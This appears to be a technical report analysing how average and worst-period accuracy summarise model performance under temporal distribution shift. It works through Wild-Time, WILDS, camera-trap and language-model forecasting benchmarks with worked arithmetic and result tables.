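The overall score also combines two years in which accuracy differed. Accuracy was 48.1% on images from 2017, and the overall score and the number of images in each year imply that it was about 54.9% on images from 2016. A worst-time score would report the 2017 figure, but it would not show that accuracy on African images was another 16 points lower. The separate breakdowns by year and by region don't show how well the model did on African images from 2017.

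To check whether the later images were simply harder, the researchers replaced half of the training images with later ones, keeping the total the same. Accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, while overall accuracy rose from 53.0% to 57.4%. The age of the training data therefore explains much of the regional failure, although the worst region still trailed the average by almost 9 points. A shortage of examples doesn't fully explain the failure, since Oceania had even fewer training images than Africa and remained the best region. The researchers suggest that Africa may have changed more over the period, and point out that its mix of land uses includes more single homes and fewer recreational facilities than the rest of the world's.

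Later, *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) compared accuracy on familiar and shifted data for many models and also found that Africa was generally the worst region. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021) found that small changes in training settings improved the satellite-image results by a relatively large margin, so 32.3% shouldn't be read as a fixed limit.

Even a score for one continent can be too broad. *OT on the Map* (2026) divided the same satellite images by country because countries on one continent differ so much. But finer divisions have a practical limit. The paper used only the 25 countries or regions with the most training images, which leaves out the places with the least data, where a model may be weakest.

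Choosing groups in advance also fails when errors depend on a combination of characteristics. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) describe a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its errors varied far more across combinations of age and race than a breakdown by age or race alone would suggest. They instead choose the characteristics that matter and a minimum group size, such as 5% of patients, and estimate the average loss in the worst possible group of at least that size. To do this, they predict each patient's expected loss from the chosen characteristics, average the highest 5% of those predictions, and correct for errors in the predictions.

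Both scores in this report are special cases of this method when groups are defined only by test period and all periods are equally large. A minimum group size of 100% of the data gives the average, and a minimum of one period gives the worst-time score. Sizes in between give the average of the worst few periods. But the method searches only for groups within data the evaluator already has, so it could not have found the first wave of H1N1 in flu data from 2003 to 2007.

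### The case for the average

Average accuracy hides how errors are spread over time, but it correctly measures their total cost when every error costs the same and every period has the same number of cases. Suppose a company sorts 10,000 e-mails a month with an average accuracy of 90% over a year. It makes 12,000 errors, and their total cost is the same whether it makes 1,000 every month or 500 in each of eleven months and 6,500 in the twelfth. Choosing a filter by its worst month could lead to more errors over the year. A filter that is 88% accurate every month has a far better worst month than one that falls to 35%, but it makes 14,400 errors.

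When the number of cases varies between periods, a model's total number of errors depends on its average accuracy over cases. A month with low accuracy but few e-mails can add fewer errors than a month with slightly reduced accuracy and many e-mails. Wild-Time weights each period equally, so its average gives the right total only if future periods have about the same number of cases.

The average also uses all the test data. On Wild-Time's satellite images, if accuracy were lowest in 2017, the worst-time score would be based on only 15% of the test images. Improving accuracy in any of the other four years would raise the average but not the worst-time score.

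The average is more stable than a single year's score because it uses more data. Yearbook has about 500 portraits per test year. At 80% accuracy, one year's score has a standard error of 1.8 points, which measures how far the choice of portraits typically moves the score. The standard error of the average over 43 such years is 0.3 points if the errors in different years are independent.

Accuracy on a single period or region usually varies more between training runs than average accuracy does. In the WILDS results, the standard deviation across runs was 0.55 points for accuracy on all later images, 1.20 for the last year and 1.25 for the worst region. In Wild-Time, ordinary training's worst-time score varied more than its average on every task except Yearbook, or five of the six. When one training run is worse than another in nearly every year, averaging over years does little to reduce the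 difference.

The argument from total cost fails when each additional error in a period does more harm than the last, or when some periods matter more than others. If the company's staff can correct 1,500 wrongly sorted e-mails a month, they can cope with 1,000 errors every month but not with 6,500 in one. In flu surveillance, Olson and colleagues argue that health officials need accurate data most in the early wave of a pandemic, which is when Google's estimates showed almost no excess illness.

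## What does the worst period show about trends and seasons?

Yao and colleagues give the worst-time score a different purpose depending on the task. For the yearbook portraits, they write that it measures robustness to trends in "time-specific visual patterns". They use the same phrase for news headlines and paper titles, which have no visual patterns, so they probably copied it between tasks. For a weather task left out of the benchmark, they write that the score measures robustness to seasonal trends. For the satellite images, they claim only that it tests robustness at the most severe shifts.

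The claim about satellite images is the easiest to defend, because the minimum always comes from the period with the lowest score. The claims about trends and seasons go further. They hold only if a reader can tell from the minimum how a model copes with a lasting drift or a repeating cycle, rather than with one bad period, and the arithmetic suggests that a reader can't.

### Four histories with the same two scores

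Suppose a model's accuracy starts at a and falls by s points every period. Over n periods:

Average = a − s(n − 1)/2

Worst = a − s(n − 1)

Gap = s(n − 1)/2

When accuracy falls steadily, the worst period is always the last one. Model C from the earlier example falls 2 points a quarter for eight quarters, so its gap is 2 × 7 / 2, or 7 points. The gap would have been 3 points after four quarters of testing and 15 after sixteen. The model gets worse at the same rate in all three tests, so most of the difference between a gap of 3 and a gap of 15 comes from how long the company kept testing.

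Unlike a trend, a seasonal pattern gives the same average and worst scores however long the test runs, as long as it covers whole cycles. If accuracy varies around a level a and falls at most B points below it, the average is a, the worst score is a − B and the gap is B. If the test stops partway through a cycle, both scores depend on which part it covered.

Suppose a shock lowers accuracy from a to a − D in k of the n periods. The worst score is a − D however long the shock lasts. The average is a − kD/n, so the gap between them is D(1 − k/n), which shrinks as the shock lasts longer. In a test of eight quarters, an 8-point drop gives a gap of 7 points if it lasts one quarter and 1 point if it lasts seven. If the drop lasts the whole test, the gap is zero. Treating a small gap as a sign of robustness would therefore favor the model whose accuracy stayed low the longest.

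Each of the four histories below has an average of 89% and a worst quarter of 82%. The last two columns assume that the pattern continues for another eight quarters with no new shock.

| Pattern | Accuracy in quarters 1 to 8 (%) | Next average | Next worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend (model C) | 96, 94, 92, 90, 88, 86, 84, 82 | 73 | 66 |
| Season | 89, 96, 89, 82, 89, 96, 89, 82 | 89 | 82 |
| Shock that passes | 90, 90, 90, 90, 82, 90, 90, 90 | 90 | 90 |
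| Shock that lasts | 96, 96, 96, 96, 82, 82, 82, 82 | 82 | 82 |

If a company treated 82% as a lower limit for the next two years, that limit would be right for the season and the lasting shock, 8 points too low for the shock that passed, and 16 points too high for the trend.

The two scores can't distinguish these cases because neither depends on the order of the quarters. Adding the date of the worst quarter helps a good deal. The low of 82% falls in quarter 8 for the trend, in quarters 4 and 8 for the season, in quarter 5 for the passing shock and from quarter 5 onwards for the lasting one. But a worst score in the final period could come from a trend, the low point of a season or a shock that has just begun, and telling these apart requires the scores around it or later ones.

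Real data can also combine a trend with a seasonal drop. If a model's accuracy declines by s points a period and the low season falls in the last period, the gap is s(n − 1)/2 + B. An evaluator who knows only the gap can't tell how much of it comes from the decline and how much from the season.

### The shapes in the official tasks

If accuracy fell steadily, the formula for a steady decline can be rearranged to give the fall per period, 2 × gap / (n − 1). The table shows this figure for ordinary training (ERM) on the five tasks where accuracy was higher early in the test than later.

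| Task | Test periods | Gap | Implied fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost | 3 years | 1.71 | 1.7 |
| arXiv | 6 years | 1.85 | 0.7 |
| MIMIC-Readmission | 2 blocks of 3 years | 1.87 | 1.2 |
| MIMIC-Mortality (ROC-AUC) | 2 blocks of 3 years | 7.09 | 4.7 |
| FMoW-Time | 5 years | 8.07 | 4.0 |

HuffPost and arXiv have nearly the same gap, but the implied decline on HuffPost is more than twice as fast because its test period is half as long.

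These rates assume that accuracy falls steadily. Yao and colleagues report that accuracy declines with time on FMoW-Time and both hospital tasks, and that models do best in the earliest test year on HuffPost and arXiv, but neither finding shows that the decline is linear. On FMoW-Time it almost certainly isn't. A steady fall with an average of 54.1% and a worst year of 46.0% would put the first test year at 62.1%, but the model scored only 58.1% on held-out images from its own training years. A fall that sped up towards the end would fit better. The WILDS results for similar satellite images also suggest this, with a drop of almost 7 points between 2016 and 2017 alone.

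On the hospital tasks, "decline" means that the later of two blocks had the lower score. Two scores aren't enough to distinguish a slow drift from a sudden and lasting change, such as a new coding system, so the implied yearly fall of 4.7 points on MIMIC-Mortality may reflect a single drop.

Accuracy on Yearbook has no steady trend. Yao and colleagues report that it fluctuates considerably and that models do better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, although the later portraits are ten years further from the training data. Yearbook's gap of 16.4 points is the largest in the benchmark and the one that a trend explains least. Applying the formula to it would give a fall of 0.8 points a year, but accuracy did not fall steadily.

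The official tasks all use periods of at least a year, so they can't show patterns that repeat every year. However, Yao and colleagues tested one dataset with monthly periods.

### Precipitation, the seasonal dataset that Wild-Time left out

Precipitation is a table of weather records from a forecasting service run by Yandex, a Russian technology company. Each row contains 123 meteorological measurements for one place and time, and the model predicts which of nine levels of precipitation occurred. Each period is one month and has roughly 600,000 to 830,000 rows.

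Yao and colleagues report training the model on data from October 2018 to April 2019 and testing it on data from May to August 2019. But the totals in their table of data sizes, 4,868,155 training rows and 3,638,229 test rows, match training from September to March and testing from April to August. In both versions, the training data cover seven months, and no calendar month appears in both the training and test periods.

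The model was trained with ERM on two splits. The standard split's training data came only from the earlier months, while the mixed split's came from all months, including the test months, so little temporal shift remained. The gaps below were calculated by subtraction.

| Training data | Average (%) | Worst month (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier months only (standard split) | 46.08 | 44.15 | 1.93 |
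| All months (mixed split) | 47.56 | 45.51 | 2.05 |

Training on the test months raised the average by only 1.5 points and the worst month by 1.4. Yao and colleagues saw no clear difference between the two splits, so they excluded the dataset, though it remains available in the Wild-Time software.

The gap between average and worst-month accuracy stayed about the same once the model had trained on the unfamiliar season, at 2.05 points compared with 1.93. It should have narrowed if it measured how badly a model copes with a season it hasn't seen. Some month was apparently harder than the others even for a model trained on plenty of examples from it. The gap therefore shows no sign of a seasonal failure, although this is the only dataset for which Yao and colleagues describe the score as a measure of seasonal robustness.

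Seasons may still reduce the accuracy of weather models. This model made 5,000 training updates on 128 rows each, for a total of 640,000 rows, or about 13% of the training set. Longer training might have led it to learn more patterns specific to its seven training months and then lose more accuracy in the test months. The records also come from around the world, and May to August is winter in the southern hemisphere, so a score for July mixes summer and winter weather. This may cancel much of the seasonal effect.

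### Why one summer isn't enough

Even a large drop on Precipitation would have been hard to interpret. If accuracy fell steadily from May to August, a gap of 1.93 points over four months would mean a loss of 1.3 points a month, or about 15 points a year. If the same fall were part of a yearly cycle, accuracy would later recover and the yearly loss would be zero. The test ends in August, before the two explanations would predict different accuracies.

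Even a full year of testing can't distinguish a trend from a seasonal pattern. Suppose a model scores 92%, 90%, 88% and 86% in four successive quarters. These scores fit a steady decline of 2 points a quarter, but they fit equally well a seasonal pattern in which the same four scores repeat every year. In the first quarter of the next year, the model would score 84% if the decline continued and 92% if the pattern were seasonal.

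One cycle has too few scores to separate a steady decline from a seasonal pattern. If a cycle has L periods, the evaluator has to estimate a typical score for each period and a rate of decline, which makes L + 1 unknowns, but one cycle provides only L scores. Two cycles provide 2L scores, so the evaluator can compare each period with the same period one cycle earlier. The seasonal effect cancels in that comparison, and a steady decline of s points per period leaves a difference of L × s points. In the example, the first quarter of the second year would be 8 points below the first quarter of the first year if the model were declining, and equal to it if the pattern were seasonal.

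Separating a trend from a seasonal pattern takes at least two yearly cycles, and even two leave one ambiguity. If every quarter's score is 8 points lower in the second year, the model may be losing 2 points a quarter, or it may have lost 8 points once, at the turn of the year, with a seasonal pattern that lowers scores more in later quarters. Both explanations fit all eight scores exactly. They differ only in the third year, when each quarter's score would fall another 8 points under a steady decline but stay the same after a single drop. Both also assume that the seasonal pattern is the same each year, which would not hold in a year with an unusually mild winter.

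*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) tested forecasting over the same four calendar months as Precipitation. It gave language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions in words, questions from news articles about events between May and August 2025. Their accuracy fell gradually from month to month. The researchers had expected this, because events further in the future should be harder to predict. That explanation is plausible, but a single run from May to August can't rule out that August's news is harder to predict every year. The number of questions also fell, from 94 in May to 47 in August, because a filter removed questions whose answers had already been settled before May. August's score is therefore the least precise, and the mix of questions may also have changed.

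The length of the training data matters too. In the standard split, the Precipitation model's training data contains no northern summer, so unfamiliarity could explain any difficulty with one. Three years of training data would include three summers. If a model trained on them still does badly every July, then July is either hard to predict or neglected in training, and newer data may not help. The worst-time score would be the same whether or not unfamiliarity was the cause.

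### Camera traps and returning seasons

Ecologists who monitor animals with fixed cameras see the seasons recur in the same place. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected images from 546 such cameras, each with at least six months of data. They divided each camera's images into 30-day intervals and merged intervals that had too few. A model learns from all intervals up to a given date, then identifies the species in the next interval.

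This is a stream test with K = 1, so the stream worst and stream average are the same, as on Wild-Time's hospital tasks. Jeon and colleagues report accuracy averaged over all intervals, so a model that fails at one camera every winter would have only a somewhat lower average.

Their method for measuring change over time also fails to distinguish seasonal changes from trends. For each pair of neighbouring intervals, they add up the absolute changes in every species' share of the images, and then take the mean over all pairs. The result can range from 0 to 2, and two cameras they show as examples score 0.12 and 0.77. Suppose a camera photographs only deer and foxes. Each step counts as 0.4 whether the share of deer alternates between 80% and 60% or falls from 80% to 60%, 40% and then 20%, even though the deer are disappearing only in the second case. Comparing intervals a year apart would reveal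 the difference, for the same reason that it separates a season from a trend in accuracy.

Jeon and colleagues also examined what happens when updates stop, using eight cameras with more than a year of data. They started with BioCLIP 2, a model that can recognise over 800,000 species without any examples from the camera. They adapted it to the first part of each camera's data, froze it, and tested it on the remaining intervals.

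| Share of intervals used before freezing | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 76.2 | 73.1 | 77.8 | 82.7 | 84.9 |

Adapting to the first quarter of the intervals made the model 3.1 points worse on later ones than leaving it alone. In a series a little over a year long, a quarter of the intervals is roughly one season, so the model could have adjusted to that season and then done worse in the others. A shortage of examples could explain the result equally well. In a separate test on 20 cameras, accuracy fell from 75.8% to 53.2% after plain retraining on small, unbalanced samples. The columns also aren't fully comparable, because a model frozen at 75% has only the last quarter of the intervals left, and one frozen at 100% has none.

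Choosing among past versions of a model would give better evidence that old data can be useful. Jeon and colleagues argue that, because seasons recur, the next interval may resemble an earlier one more than the latest one, so the newest version isn't always the best. For each interval, they picked the past or current version that scored highest on it, and accuracy improved. But a user can't do this in advance, because it requires the correct answers for the next interval. Picking the highest of several scores would also raise accuracy somewhat even without seasons.

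Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, take nearly the opposite view. They suggest that, for neural networks that make predictions from tables, the examples closest in time to the test are the most useful for training because they tend to resemble it most. On the TabReD benchmark, training right up to the start of the test gave better results than leaving a gap before it. The two views are compatible. Last month is the best guide to this month when the data follow a trend, but the same month last year may be better when they are seasonal. If the data have both patterns, a model needs some recent examples and some from the same season a year earlier.

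Cai and Ye criticise Wild-Time for treating periods as separate domains and neglecting the continuity of time. The criticism also applies to the average and worst-time scores, since both ignore the order of the periods. Cai and Ye also found that trends and repeating patterns visible in the raw data faded in their networks' deeper layers. To address this, they give the model the date in a form based on a Fourier series, which builds a repeating pattern from waves of different lengths, together with a term for the trend. They report that this improved all the models they tried.

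The remedy should work better for seasons than for trends. The yearly wave has the same value next July as it had last July, so it stays within the range the model was trained on, whereas the trend term keeps moving outside that range. The model also needs a long enough history to learn the wave, and the seven training months of Precipitation cover less than one full cycle.

### Language models month by month

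News questions allow longer tests because every month brings new events. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, generated 31,510 questions from daily news between January 2020 and December 2024, about half true/false and half multiple-choice. The models had to answer from what they had learned in training. Questions about events before a model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends, mainly test memory, while questions about later events test prediction.

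All the models are from 2024 or earlier, so their accuracy levels are out of date, but the trends over time are still informative. Between the start and end of the period, average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true/false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions. The table shows the yearly multiple-choice results for three models, from which the averages and gaps are calculated.

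| Model | Knowledge cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 44.4 | 41.5 | 43.1 | 45.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6 | 70.6 | 66.8 | 56.4 | 51.6 | 63.2 | 11.6 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | April 2024 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 61.8 | 72.0 | 10.2 |

GPT-4 and Claude-3.5-Sonnet have similar gaps, and both do worst in 2024. But GPT-4 fell most in 2023, by 10.4 points, while Claude fell most in 2024, by 7.5 points. Each of these drops came in the year of the model's cutoff. GPT-3.5 fell most in 2022, the first full year after its cutoff, and its worst year wasn't the last one tested. By the end of the test, GPT-4's decline had slowed while Claude's was still speeding up. The average and worst-time scores don't show this difference, even when the worst year is reported with them.

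Dai and colleagues come closer to measuring a trend. They fit a line to accuracy over time and track how its slope changes as they add months. For Llama-3-8B, a smaller model from Meta, the slope steepened from about −0.06 points a month near its cutoff in March 2023 to about −0.13 by the end of that year. Unlike the minimum, a slope depends on the order of the months and doesn't tend to get worse just because the test is longer.

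Their monthly curves are less suited to finding a shock. Each point is an average over five months, so a 20-point drop in a single month would appear as a 4-point dip spread over five months. Some changes in the data also have little to do with the news. The researchers switched to newer models for writing the questions after September 2024, which could have affected the last three months. They also counted refusals to answer as errors, which helped lower the score of Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B to 36% on true/false questions in 2024, when guessing would score 50%. Some of the lowest scores therefore reflect a model's reluctance to answer questions about the future as well as its lack of knowledge.

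More recent models show both sudden and gradual losses of accuracy. For *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 four-option multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, about financial facts that became public that month. Guessing scores 25%. For each model, they first tested whether accuracy had fallen at all, then fitted the monthly scores with a line that starts at a high level, declines steadily and ends at a low level.

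Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2025, dropped from 37.0% on questions about January 2025 to 27.2% on questions about February, and then fluctuated around the lower level. This looks like a lasting shock. Claude Haiku 5.5, released a year later, began to decline on questions about October 2025 and did not reach its low level until those about June 2026. For the older model, the formula for a lasting shock suggests that the gap between average and worst accuracy would be misleading, because the score would look steadier the longer the model had been out of date. With a drop of about 10 points, the gap in a twelve-month test would be about 8 points if two months were at the low level, but less than 2 if ten months were.

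A shape fitted to monthly scores is also uncertain. When Li, Wan and colleagues repeated the analysis of Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 resampled sets of questions, only 45.7% of the sets again gave February 2025 as the start of the low level, and the middle 90% of the dates ran from July 2024 to April 2025. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, every resample gave a date within a month of June 2026. The date of a bad period is worth reporting, but sometimes only as a range. *LLMLagBench* (2025) also looks for lasting changes rather than a single worst month. It had 1,713 questions about five years of news, or roughly 30 a month, which is too few to measure any one month reliably.

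These declines come from tests of knowledge about particular months, and not every skill declines in the same way. *Test of Time* (2025) tested several models on mathematics and physics questions from the 26 months from May 2023 to June 2025. Accuracy didn't fall consistently after the models' cutoffs, and in several cases it rose slightly. Comparing blocks of two to five months on either side of the cutoff, which smooths out much of the monthly noise, gave the same result. A model can therefore lose most of its accuracy on last month's company earnings and still solve newly written physics problems about as well as before.

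## Do the two scores favour different models?

In Yao and colleagues' 2022 results, training methods with a high average usually have a high worst-time score too. But on five of the six tasks, the method with the best average doesn't have the best worst-time score, so a developer who picks the top method would often choose a different one depending on which score they used.

The comparison covers thirteen methods on the two image tasks and eleven on the rest, because two work only on images. Most, like ERM, train on data from all the training periods together. Mixup trains on blends of two examples and their labels. SWA (stochastic weight averaging) averages the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, from several points in a training run. CORAL-T penalises differences between time windows in the mean and covariance of the model's internal features, and GroupDRO-T minimises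 the loss in the worst window.

Four incremental methods instead update a single model on each training period in order. Fine-tuning does only this, while EWC (elastic weight consolidation) also slows changes to the parameters that mattered most in earlier periods. SI and A-GEM limit forgetting in other ways.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With m methods, and d for the difference between a method's two ranks, the formula is:

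Rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

On Yearbook, GroupDRO-T changes rank the most, from twelfth by average accuracy to ninth by worst-year accuracy. The squared rank differences for all thirteen methods add up to 32, so the rank correlation is 1 − 192/2,184, or 0.91. The table gives this correlation for every task, along with the number of pairs of methods that the two scores put in opposite orders.

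| Task | Rank correlation | Pairs in opposite orders | Best average | Best worst-time score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 0.91 | 10 of 78 | SWA, 84.25 | Fine-tuning, 69.62 |
| FMoW-Time | 0.95 | 6 of 78 | ERM, 54.07 | SWA, 46.01 |
| MIMIC-Readmission | 0.96 | 2 of 55 | EWC, 66.40 | EWC, 64.69 |
| MIMIC-Mortality | 0.86 | 5 of 55 | CORAL-T, 77.98 | GroupDRO-T, 71.40 |
| HuffPost | 0.66 | 13 of 55 | Mixup, 71.18 | SWA, 69.52 |
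| arXiv | 0.99 | 1 of 55 | EWC, 50.40 | Fine-tuning, 48.19 |

The two scores rank about one in eight pairs of Yearbook methods differently, and nearly one in four pairs on HuffPost. The correlation for MIMIC-Readmission is probably a little low, because the appendix lists the same worst-time score and standard deviation for GroupDRO-T and CORAL-T, while the main results list a lower score for GroupDRO-T. Using that lower score raises the correlation to 0.99.

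The two scores rank methods similarly partly because the worst period also counts towards the average. The hospital tasks have only two test periods, so the worst one makes up half of the average and the two rankings are almost certain to be related. On Yearbook, the worst period makes up only one forty-third of the average, so the correlation of 0.91 there is better evidence that methods that do well in ordinary years also tend to do well in their worst year.

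### Are the reversals larger than the differences between training runs?

On FMoW-Time and arXiv, the best model differs between the two scores, but the margins are less than 0.1 points. On FMoW-Time, ERM leads SWA by 0.01 points on average and trails it by 0.01 in the worst year. On arXiv, the corresponding margins between EWC and fine-tuning are 0.09 and 0.01.

The other three reversals have larger margins, but the scores also varied between each method's three training runs. The table compares each margin with its standard error, calculated from the standard deviations that Yao and colleagues report.

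| Task | Lead on average | Standard error | Lead on worst period | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | SWA over fine-tuning, 2.27 | 1.97 | Fine-tuning over SWA, 1.72 | 3.18 |
| HuffPost | Mixup over SWA, 0.20 | 0.68 | SWA over mixup, 0.63 | 0.23 |
| MIMIC-Mortality | CORAL-T over GroupDRO-T, 1.10 | 3.11 | GroupDRO-T over CORAL-T, 6.59 | 7.38 |

The two scores favour different models only if one model really leads on average and another really leads at the worst time. The results don't establish both leads on any of the three tasks. On Yearbook and MIMIC-Mortality, all four margins are close to their standard errors or smaller. On HuffPost, SWA's lead over mixup in the worst year is 2.8 times its standard error, but with only three runs per method, chance alone would produce a ratio that large about one time in ten, and this is the most striking of several comparisons. Mixup's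 lead on average is well within the noise. A cautious reader would conclude that SWA is at least as good as mixup on HuffPost by either score.

The four incremental methods have the four smallest gaps between average and worst-time accuracy on both Yearbook and HuffPost. On Yearbook, their gaps are 12.4 to 14.0 points, compared with 15.1 to 18.4 for the other nine methods. On HuffPost, this difference accounts for most of the disagreement between the two scores, whose rank correlation is 0.96 among the seven methods that aren't incremental.

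Whether updating a model in date order narrows or widens the gap between its two scores depends on the task. Yao and colleagues point out that this kind of training biases a model towards the last few training periods, which might help if later data resemble them. But on arXiv the four incremental methods have the four largest gaps, and on MIMIC-Mortality their gaps are larger than those of every other method except CORAL-T.

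### A doubtful entry for CORAL-T

CORAL-T has the best average on MIMIC-Mortality and only the sixth-best worst-time score, which makes it the clearest reversal in the benchmark. The figures behind it are hard to believe. With two test periods, the better score is twice the average minus the worse one:

2 × 77.98 − 64.81 = 91.15

So CORAL-T would have ranked patients from one later block better than it ranked held-out patients from its own training years, where it scored 88.77. By the same calculation, the other ten methods score between 73 and 83 in their better block.

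A score above the ID score is possible, because one block may be easier. When Yao and colleagues trained ERM on a mixed split, it scored 88.67 in one test block and, by the same subtraction, 93.33 in the other. But unlike CORAL-T, that model had trained on patients from both blocks.

The standard deviations add to the doubt. Across runs, CORAL-T's average had a standard deviation of only 2.57, while its worst-time score had one of 10.8. That can happen only if the better block's score moved in the opposite direction, with a standard deviation of at least 5.6. Three runs with a mean of 91.15 and a standard deviation that large must include one above 94. So in at least one run, CORAL-T would have done better on future patients than ERM typically did after training on patients from those same years.

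Two variants of CORAL-T have more typical scores. With non-overlapping time windows, it scored 71.57 on average and 65.77 at worst. With less training data, it scored 71.55 and 66.01. These results suggest that CORAL-T's worst-time score of 64.81 is about right and its average of 77.98 is too high. But the original CORAL method, without the adaptation to time, has almost as wide a gap (76.83 and 64.62), so the method itself may partly explain the gap. The appendix also gives two values for the strength of CORAL's penalty on this task, 1.0 in a table and 0.1 in the text.

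Only the scores of the individual runs could settle the question. Without CORAL-T, the two scores rank the models on MIMIC-Mortality in the same order, so all of the disagreement on this task comes from one doubtful entry.

### Later comparisons on the same data

Few later papers report both scores. *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (Liu, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports them for about twenty methods. Temporal domain generalisation means training models on dated data so that they work on future data without retraining. The paper's own method, TEA, first trains one model on all the training periods. It then fine-tunes that model on each period in turn, saves a version for each, and averages the versions' parameters, giving the most weight to versions that seem closest to where the parameters are heading.

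The experiments tested methods on seven datasets, including four from Wild-Time, each in two settings. In one setting, a method has all the training periods at once, and in the other, the periods arrive in order. In the published tables, the same method has both the best average and the best worst-time score in thirteen of the fourteen comparisons.

The exception is a dataset of handwritten digits that rotate a little further in each period, and it appears to be an error. SWAD, another method that averages parameters, has the best reported average there at 94.51%, ahead of TEA at 94.47%, while TEA leads on the worst period by almost 4 points. But SWAD scored 97.93% in the first of the three test periods and 84.89% in the worst, so an average of 94.51% would require 100.7% in the remaining one. A perfect score there would bring its average to 94.27%, which is still below TEA's. TEA must therefore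 have the better average as well, so the same method has the best result on both scores in all fourteen comparisons.

On Yearbook, when the training periods are available together, an older method called gradient interpolation beats TEA on both scores, with average accuracy of 96.37% against 95.95% and worst-time accuracy of 95.73% against 94.80%. Liu and colleagues nevertheless write that TEA outperforms all the alternatives in this setting.

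The rest of the ranking also changes little. The rank correlation between the two scores is 0.99 for the ten methods on Yearbook. On HuffPost, it is 0.97 for the nine methods with access to all training years and 0.87 for the nine that receive the years in order.

Liu and colleagues tested on the same three years of HuffPost data with the same language model, so their results are a check on the small gaps that Yao and colleagues found for the incremental methods in 2022. The pattern reversed. EWC, SI and A-GEM had gaps of 1.9 to 2.5 points, larger than those of ERM, mixup, LISA (a relative of mixup), CORAL and IRM (an older method for learning patterns that hold in every period). The 2022 pattern probably came from details of how Yao and colleagues trained the models, so it gives no reason to expect incremental training to protect a news classifier's accuracy in its worst year.

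The two papers' scores on Yearbook aren't directly comparable. Liu and colleagues divide the dataset into 16 training periods and 5 test periods. If these are equally long, each covers four years, and the test covers only the last twenty. Longer periods smooth out bad years, and this test would leave out the difficult early 1980s. ERM's gap is only 1.7 points in their test, compared with 16.4 in the 2022 paper. They also don't report the spread between runs, so some of the narrower wins may be due to chance. On FMoW-Time, for example, one method has the best worst-time score by 0.05 points when the periods arrive in order.

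*Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) kept the features learned by each of Wild-Time's Yearbook models and trained a new final model on those features, with a different weighting of the training data. Accuracy rose for most methods but stayed about the same for GroupDRO and SwaV, one of the two methods that work only on images. Adjusting the last step can therefore help some methods and not others, which is another reason not to treat the 2022 ranking as settled.

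Larger models have since raised the scores. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on Yearbook, HuffPost and arXiv. With ordinary training, a large pretrained image model misclassified 12.5% of future Yearbook portraits, compared with 20.5% for the small network in 2022. The paper's method, LoTiC, learns how a small set of parameters changes over time and continues that change into the future. It reduced the error rate to 6.1%.

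They report only one error rate for each future test and none for the worst period. LoTiC's average accuracy of 93.9% on Yearbook covers 44 years, which is too many for the average to set a useful lower limit on accuracy in a single year. The improvement might come mostly from the hard years or mostly from the easier ones.

A lead on both scores in one study may not carry over to another. In the 2025 study, TEA beat ERM on Yearbook by 7.5 points in average accuracy and 8.0 points in worst-time accuracy. Cai and colleagues used larger models and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. In their tests, TEA had a slightly higher error rate than ERM (13.8% compared with 12.5%).

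The largest model used for the text tasks is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, whose knowledge cutoff falls years after the last HuffPost headlines. Ordinary training gave an error rate of 19.3%, far below the 29.6% reported in 2022, but the model's original training data probably included a good deal about the years the headlines cover. Neither an average nor a worst-time score on these headlines would show how well it handles news from after its cutoff.

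### Every training cut-off against every test year

Holzinger and Colletti use more of the possible tests than a single split does, but they summarise them only with averages. For Yearbook, they cover 104 years between 1905 and 2013. They train a model on all portraits up to each year in turn and test it on every year, which fills a table they call a drift matrix. M_ij is the accuracy in year j of a model trained up to year i. They reduce the table to three numbers:

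In-distribution score = mean of M_ii

Future score = mean of M_ij over all cells with j > i

Decay = in-distribution score − future score

They compared 21 image models, training each with five random seeds. Twelve were trained only on the portraits: convolutional networks (CNNs), ResNets (a deeper type of CNN), vision transformers, and simple networks. The other nine had been pretrained on large general image collections. The researchers kept these models frozen and trained only a new final layer.

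The convolutional networks had the highest future scores but also lost the most accuracy. Across all 21 models, those with higher future scores tended to decay more, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Ranking the models by smallest decay would therefore nearly reverse their ranking by average accuracy. A worst-time score avoids this problem because it measures accuracy rather than loss of accuracy, so a model that starts with low accuracy can't score well just by losing little of it.

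Holzinger and Colletti argue that convolutional networks decay more because they learn precise features, which separate the classes well in the training years but become less informative as fashions and photography change. Maps of which pixels most affected the predictions show that the largest convolutional network relied mainly on the eyes once it had been trained on portraits up to 1970, while a simple network used the whole picture.

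The results for individual training cut-offs complicate this explanation. The first column below gives the range of decay over the models in each family, averaged over all cut-offs. The other columns give family averages for two cut-offs.

| Family | Decay, all cut-offs | Future score, 1944 | Decay, 1944 | Future score, 1978 | Decay, 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 12.3 to 13.9 | 80.3 | 16.7 | 87.1 | −5.3 |
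| ResNet | 12.3 to 13.9 | 82.0 | 16.2 | 88.0 | −1.4 |
| Simple network | 7.1 to 12.7 | 70.0 | 12.4 | 79.0 | −4.8 |
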